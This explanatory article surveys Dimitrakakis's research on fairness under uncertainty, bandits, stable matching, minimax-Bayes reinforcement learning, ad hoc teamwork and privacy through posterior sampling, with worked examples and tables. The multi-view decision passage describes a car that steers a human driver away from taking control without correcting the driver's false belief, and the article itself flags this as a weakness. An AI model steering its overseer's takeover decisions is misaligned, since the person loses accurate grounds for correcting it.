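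The evaluation set was small for such a fine-grained comparison. The records contained 141 combinations of the ordinary attributes and 12 of the sensitive ones, which makes up to 1,692 types of person, more than the number of people in the set. The researchers warn that fairness measured on so small a sample is imprecise. In tests on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities, averaging over models achieved the same utility with less unfairness, which supports the result.

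In another COMPAS test, the system received data on a person's outcome only after one of its two possible decisions, just as a court can observe reoffending only among people it releases. Here the average-model approach did worse than the Bayesian method even when fairness had no weight. The Bayesian method accounted for the information a decision would provide, but only one step ahead, because planning over many steps takes too much computation. A bank using such a method might never lend to a group it knows little about, because one loan would provide almost no information, even though fifty might show that the group repays reliably.

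*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) supports the concern about scarce data but draws a different conclusion. O'Neill and Costello grouped people in Adult, a standard dataset, who were identical on every recorded attribute. They found 37% of non-white people in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Evidence about minorities is therefore often weaker even in a large dataset. With a uniform prior, a Bayesian estimate of a group's reoffending rate is 20% if none of three people in the group has reoffended, but about 1% if none of 100 has.

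O'Neill and Costello require a classifier to treat identical people identically, which rules out the randomised decisions that Bayesian Fairness allows. If 50 of 100 identical people reoffend, the classifier makes no prediction for any of them. On three datasets, including COMPAS, it was more accurate than the standard methods on the groups for which it made predictions. However, the hardest cases still need a decision, and a judge who gets no prediction may decide on bail less fairly than a lottery would.

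### Choosing and matching people

Uncertainty about individuals raises a fairness question even when the decision-maker knows the groups well. *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2017) considers an employer who repeatedly chooses which of several groups to hire from. Suppose candidates from group 1 are always worth 1, while those from group 2 have a 40% chance of being worth 2 and are otherwise worth 0. Group 1 has the higher average, 1 against 0.8, so an employer who maximises expected value never hires from group 2, even though the candidate from group 2 would be better 40% of the time.

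Calibrated fairness, which is unrelated to the calibration standard above, requires the employer to choose from each group as often as that group has the best candidate. Here that means 60% and 40%, which lowers the average value of a hire from 1 to 0.92. An employer who does not yet know the groups can first try each equally, then use an algorithm that simulates a candidate from each group using its posterior and hires from the group whose simulated candidate is best. Liu and colleagues proved that, for candidates who either succeed or fail, the average departure from calibrated fairness shrinks towards zero as hiring continues. The case for this standard weakens as the employer learns more about the actual candidates, since an interview could show which of them is better.

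When an employer picks a whole team, a candidate's merit depends on who else is in it. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues, 2021) measures merit by how much utility would change, on average, if the current policy always included the candidate. In its example, the team of Alice and Bob is worth 2, Alice and Carlos 1, Carlos and David 1, and any other team 0. The Shapley value, a standard measure of contribution from game theory, ranks Bob and Carlos equally. But if the employer never picks David without Alice, the paper's measure is 1/12 for Bob and −1/12 for Carlos.

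They call a policy meritocratic if changing it to always add any one person would not improve the result, and if people with a higher chance of selection contribute at least as much as those they could swap places with. Always choosing the best team meets this definition. Always choosing Carlos and David also meets it, even though Alice and Bob would be worth twice as much, because no single addition or swap improves on Carlos and David. The definition therefore protects people from being passed over one at a time, but still allows a poor choice of the whole team.

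Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated admissions to a Norwegian master's programme, with 200 applicants and a utility based on results in three courses. Requiring the admission rates of men and women to differ by no more than 10 points lowered the utility of every method except random selection and increased departures from meritocracy. Whether the requirement conflicts with merit depends on what the faculty values, because merit here means contribution to the faculty's utility. If that utility leaves out something important, such as opening a profession to women, so does the measure of merit.

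In some markets, both sides have preferences. A matching of workers to firms is stable if no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their current partners. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching for Two-Sided Markets Under Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies a platform that knows the firms' preferences but must learn the workers' preferences from noisy ratings after each trial match. The platform looks for the stable matching that is best for the workers.

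They use an example with three workers and three firms to show why the platform must sometimes try matches it expects to be unstable. Worker 3 actually prefers firm 3, but early ratings make firm 1 look better. In every matching that could be stable, worker 3 goes to firm 3. If the platform tries only those matchings, it never gets another rating of worker 3 at firm 1 and never corrects the mistake. As a result, workers 1 and 2 each stay with their second choice.

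The researchers' most efficient method learns each worker's preferences only as far down the list as the matching requires. In simulations it needed the fewest trial matchings, although they have not proved how many it needs in general. With 20 workers and 20 firms, their simpler elimination methods had not ruled out a single pair after 54,000 rounds. Some people also bear the burden of trials that benefit others. Worker 3, for example, ends up at firm 3 either way, so trying worker 3 at firm 1 benefits only the other two workers.

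## How does his work use uncertainty to make decisions robust and private?

*Bayesian Fairness* averages over possible models of the world, with weights that depend on a prior somebody has to choose. Dimitrakakis has also studied what a system should do when nobody can justify one prior over another. Separately, he and his colleagues showed that a suitable prior can help protect the privacy of the people in the data.

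### Planning for what the robot will learn

In Bayesian reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a prior over environments and updates it after every step. It chooses actions both for their reward and for the information they provide. Suppose the parcel robot earns 6 per delivery on its usual route. A new corridor earns 10 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked, and the robot thinks these are equally likely. For a single delivery, the usual route is better because the corridor earns only 5 on average. For two deliveries, the robot should try the corridor first. The first delivery earns 5 on average. The second earns 10 if the corridor was open, or 6 on the usual route if it was blocked, which averages 8. The expected total is 13, against 12 for using the usual route twice.

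Such a plan has to specify an action for everything the robot might have seen so far. If each action has two possible outcomes, planning ten steps ahead means choosing an action for 1,023 sequences of outcomes, and planning thirty steps ahead means doing so for more than a billion. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can generally only approximate the best plan. One shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then updates its posterior. On its first delivery, the robot would have a 50% chance of trying the corridor, and it would not need to calculate the value of the information it might gain.

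Dimitrakakis thinks most of the basic theory of decision making under uncertainty was in place by the 1960s but is impractical to apply in general, and he looks for good approximations. He and Ronald Ortner of the University of Leoben wrote a textbook on the subject, *Decision making under uncertainty and reinforcement learning* (2022).

### Preparing for the worst prior

The robot's even chance for the corridor was a guess. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace such guesses with a game, in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the prior that hurts it most. Neither sees the other's choice. If nature tried to minimise the agent's reward, it could simply choose a world where every reward is zero, and the agent would learn nothing from preparing for it. The game therefore uses regret:

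min over policies π of [ max over priors of the expected regret of π ]

For a single delivery, the robot's regret is:

| Robot's choice | Corridor open | Corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 4 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 6 |

With an even prior, the robot takes the usual route and risks a regret of 4. If it tries the corridor at random 40% of the time, its expected regret is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 when the corridor is open and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 when it is blocked. No other policy has a lower worst case. The worst prior gives the corridor a 60% chance of being open, which makes the two routes equally good. Knowing this prior is not enough to find the right policy, because always taking the corridor is also a best response to it but risks a regret of 6.

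This protection increases average regret when a good prior is available. For example, if such corridors are open only 10% of the time, the usual route has an average regret of 0.4, while the 40% policy still has 2.4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the game has a solution when there are finitely many possible environments, the rewards are known and the task has a fixed length. They left open whether this extends to continuous families of priors. In a bandit problem with two options that each succeed or fail, they found that the worst prior was close to uniform but put slightly more weight on very high and very low success rates. This prior was the same for both options, so the agent started with no hint about which was better. The worst prior changed with the number of options and with how much future rewards counted, so no single prior is the cautious choice for every problem.

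They then generated five sets of 16 random environments. As expected, the minimax policy, which minimises worst-case regret, had much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. A harder test allowed infinitely many environments, each with five states and two actions, over 1,000 steps. The method could find only an approximate solution, with no guarantee, but its policy was still the most robust overall across six priors.

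### Helping a person who has the wrong model

A person working with a machine has their own model of the environment, which may be wrong. In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) studied two agents who have the same goal but disagree about the environment's dynamics. The agent with the correct model commits to a policy, and the other responds according to its own beliefs. A reviewer of the paper for NIPS (2017) described the intended situation as a self-driving car whose human driver can take control at any time.

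Suppose a fast trip is worth 10, a moderate one 8, and a trip with the person driving 6, and a skid subtracts 20. The car correctly predicts that it will not skid at either speed. The person believes the chance of a skid is 40% at the fast speed and 5% at the moderate one, with no chance of one when they drive themselves. To the person, a fast trip looks worth 10 − 8 = 2, and a moderate one 8 − 1 = 7. If the car commits to driving fast, the person takes over and the trip is worth 6. If it commits to the moderate speed, the person leaves it alone and the trip is worth 8, so the car does better by giving up its ideal plan for one the person will accept.

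Dimitrakakis and colleagues developed an algorithm for computing such policies and found in experiments that steering the other agent could bring large gains. The car may need only a rough idea of what the person believes. In the example, the moderate speed works as long as the person puts the chance of a skid below 10%. In an earlier version of the project, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (2017), Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues likewise found that the AI could help without an accurate picture of the person's model.

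The assumption that the machine has the correct model matters more. If the road is icy and the true chance of a skid at the moderate speed is 20%, that trip is worth only 4, and the car has led the person to forgo a takeover worth 6. Steering also leaves the person's mistaken belief in place, whereas telling them about the road might have corrected it.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Sometimes a machine must cooperate with partners without a model of them or any agreed conventions, a problem called *ad hoc teamwork*. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies the game against nature to this problem, except that nature chooses the machine's partners rather than its environment. Training alternates between raising the probability of the partners with whom the policy does worst and improving the policy for the new mix.

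"Worst" can mean the lowest utility or the highest regret, and they can lead to different behaviour. In the corridor example, a robot that maximises its worst-case utility always takes the usual route, which guarantees 6. A robot that minimises its worst-case regret tries the corridor 40% of the time, because missing an open corridor also counts as a loss. Using regret also keeps training from concentrating on a partner who ruins every task, just as it rules out the world without rewards. But computing regret requires the best achievable score with each partner, which can take a separate training run for each.

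The first experiment used a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets 0. The training partners were nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. The policies also played against copies of themselves. The table shows total payoffs with the training partners.

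| Training method | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise worst-case utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| All partners equally often | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Only copies of itself | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |

The policy that maximised worst-case utility mostly defected. Defecting earns 3 against a constant defector, the most possible. But two constant defectors also earn 3 each when they play each other, although each could have earned 12 by cooperating, a regret of 9. The policy trained to minimise worst-case regret gave up 0.74 of its guaranteed payoff and more than halved its worst regret.

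Villin and colleagues then tested the policies with 512 new partners whose behaviour was close to that of the original nine. Each minimax policy again did best on its own worst-case measure, and the one trained on utility also had the highest average payoff, 8.34. Their theory limits how much the worst payoff can fall when the partners change slightly, but the limit for this experiment is 11.25 points, far more than the 3 points at stake, so it guarantees little here.

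The second experiment was a cooking game in which two players who see only part of the kitchen deliver tomato soups, worth 20 points each. The researchers trained ten partners with different degrees of selfishness and caution, and ten more for testing. The table shows scores with the test partners, averaged over two kitchens and three runs, with standard errors. "Earlier versions of itself" means the policy was trained with partners drawn from its own training history.

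| Training method | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise worst-case utility | 196 ± 6 | 66 ± 7 | 266 ± 10 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 172 ± 15 | 65 ± 16 | 248 ± 28 |
| All partners equally often | 151 ± 20 | 34 ± 6 | 327 ± 14 |
| Earlier versions of itself | 152 ± 17 | 17 ± 12 | 370 ± 20 |
| Only copies of itself | 117 ± 13 | 7 ± 4 | 368 ± 12 |

With their worst partner, the minimax policies delivered about three soups, while the policy trained with all partners equally often delivered fewer than two. The two minimax methods scored too closely on the worst-case measures to rank one above the other. With a third set of partners, from the Melting Pot benchmark, maximising utility was clearly better than the regret method, even on regret (118 against 187). Villin and colleagues suggest that this was because the regret method needs estimates of the best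 achievable scores, and theirs were too rough.

Besides encouraging caution, concentrating on difficult partners seems to have sped up learning, much as a good curriculum does. Training with all partners equally often should give the best average with those same partners, but it averaged 210, while the utility method averaged 267. The utility method's worst score fell from 225 with its training partners to 66 with the new ones. All the partners were programs, so the experiments do not show how the policies would cope with people.

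### Privacy from a random draw

Posterior sampling, the shortcut for planning, can also hide individual records. Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Privacy for Bayesian Inference through Posterior Sampling*, consider a statistician who holds sensitive data and answers questions from someone untrustworthy. The statistician draws one or more samples from the posterior and answers every question from those samples alone. Differential privacy with a privacy loss of ε requires that, for any possible output,

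P(output | data) ≤ e^ε × P(output | data with one record changed)

Their Theorem 8 shows that if changing one record changes the log-likelihood by at most L under every model the prior allows, then one posterior sample has a privacy loss of at most 2L. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the data. *Privacy for Free* (2015) contains a parallel result for models with bounded log-likelihood.

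The proof, which also appears in the preprint *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (2013), shows why L counts twice. The posterior probability of a model is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the average likelihood over all models. Changing a record can multiply the likelihood by up to e^L and divide the average by as much.

Suppose each record is a coin toss, and the prior limits the coin's chance of heads to between 0.1 and 0.9. Changing one toss from tails to heads multiplies the likelihood by at most 0.9/0.1 = 9, so L = ln 9 and the privacy loss is at most 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39. If the prior allows only 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio is at most 1.5 and the bound falls to 2 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.81. Someone who knows every other toss, and thinks yours is equally likely to be heads or tails, could become at most 69% sure of it after seeing one sample under the narrower prior,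 compared with almost 99% under the wider one.

Each additional sample raises the bound on privacy loss by the same amount, so the bound for ten samples under the narrow prior is 8.1. More samples make the answers more accurate, but halving the sampling error requires four times as many samples, which quadruples the bound. Asking more questions about the same samples adds no privacy loss.

A narrow prior can also make the answers wrong. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, a prior that stops at 0.6 will never produce a sample above 0.6, however many tosses there are. With no limits on the prior, L is infinite, because a coin that never lands heads gives a single head zero probability. Dimitrakakis and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees appear very weak for standard priors unless the statistician modifies those priors. The modification also limits how far one corrupted record can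 shift the posterior.

A serious objection is that posterior sampling can waste data. With 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A single posterior sample adds a random error of about the same size, which raises the total to 2.2 points, the same as using only 500 tosses. The usual alternative is to add noise to the number of heads. For the same privacy loss of 0.81, the noise is typically under two heads, and the total error stays at about 1.6 points.

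Posterior sampling is easier to defend where a statistician already uses Bayesian methods, or where the data have no short summary to add noise to. Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri (2017) later improved the method in *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling*, using a related definition of privacy that accounts for the steadying effect of the prior. They increased privacy by either strengthening the prior or giving the data less weight, and their methods beat existing ones in specific situations. In the coin example, counting each toss as half a toss would halve the bound from 4.39 to 2.20, but the posterior would be as uncertain as if there were half as many tosses.

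Dimitrakakis and Tossou have also worked on private algorithms for bandit problems, where privacy can increase regret because the learner's choices depend on the data being protected. Suppose a clinic has tried two treatments on 100 patients each, and 60 recovered with one and 50 with the other. If it adds enough noise to both counts to limit the privacy loss to a strict 0.1, it will choose the worse treatment for the next patient about 28% of the time. With 600 and 500 recoveries among 1,000 patients each, it would do so only about one time in 7,000. But if the clinic adds fresh noise before every new patient, the privacy losses add up, as they do with repeated posterior samples. It therefore has to update its choice less often, add more noise, or accept weaker privacy.
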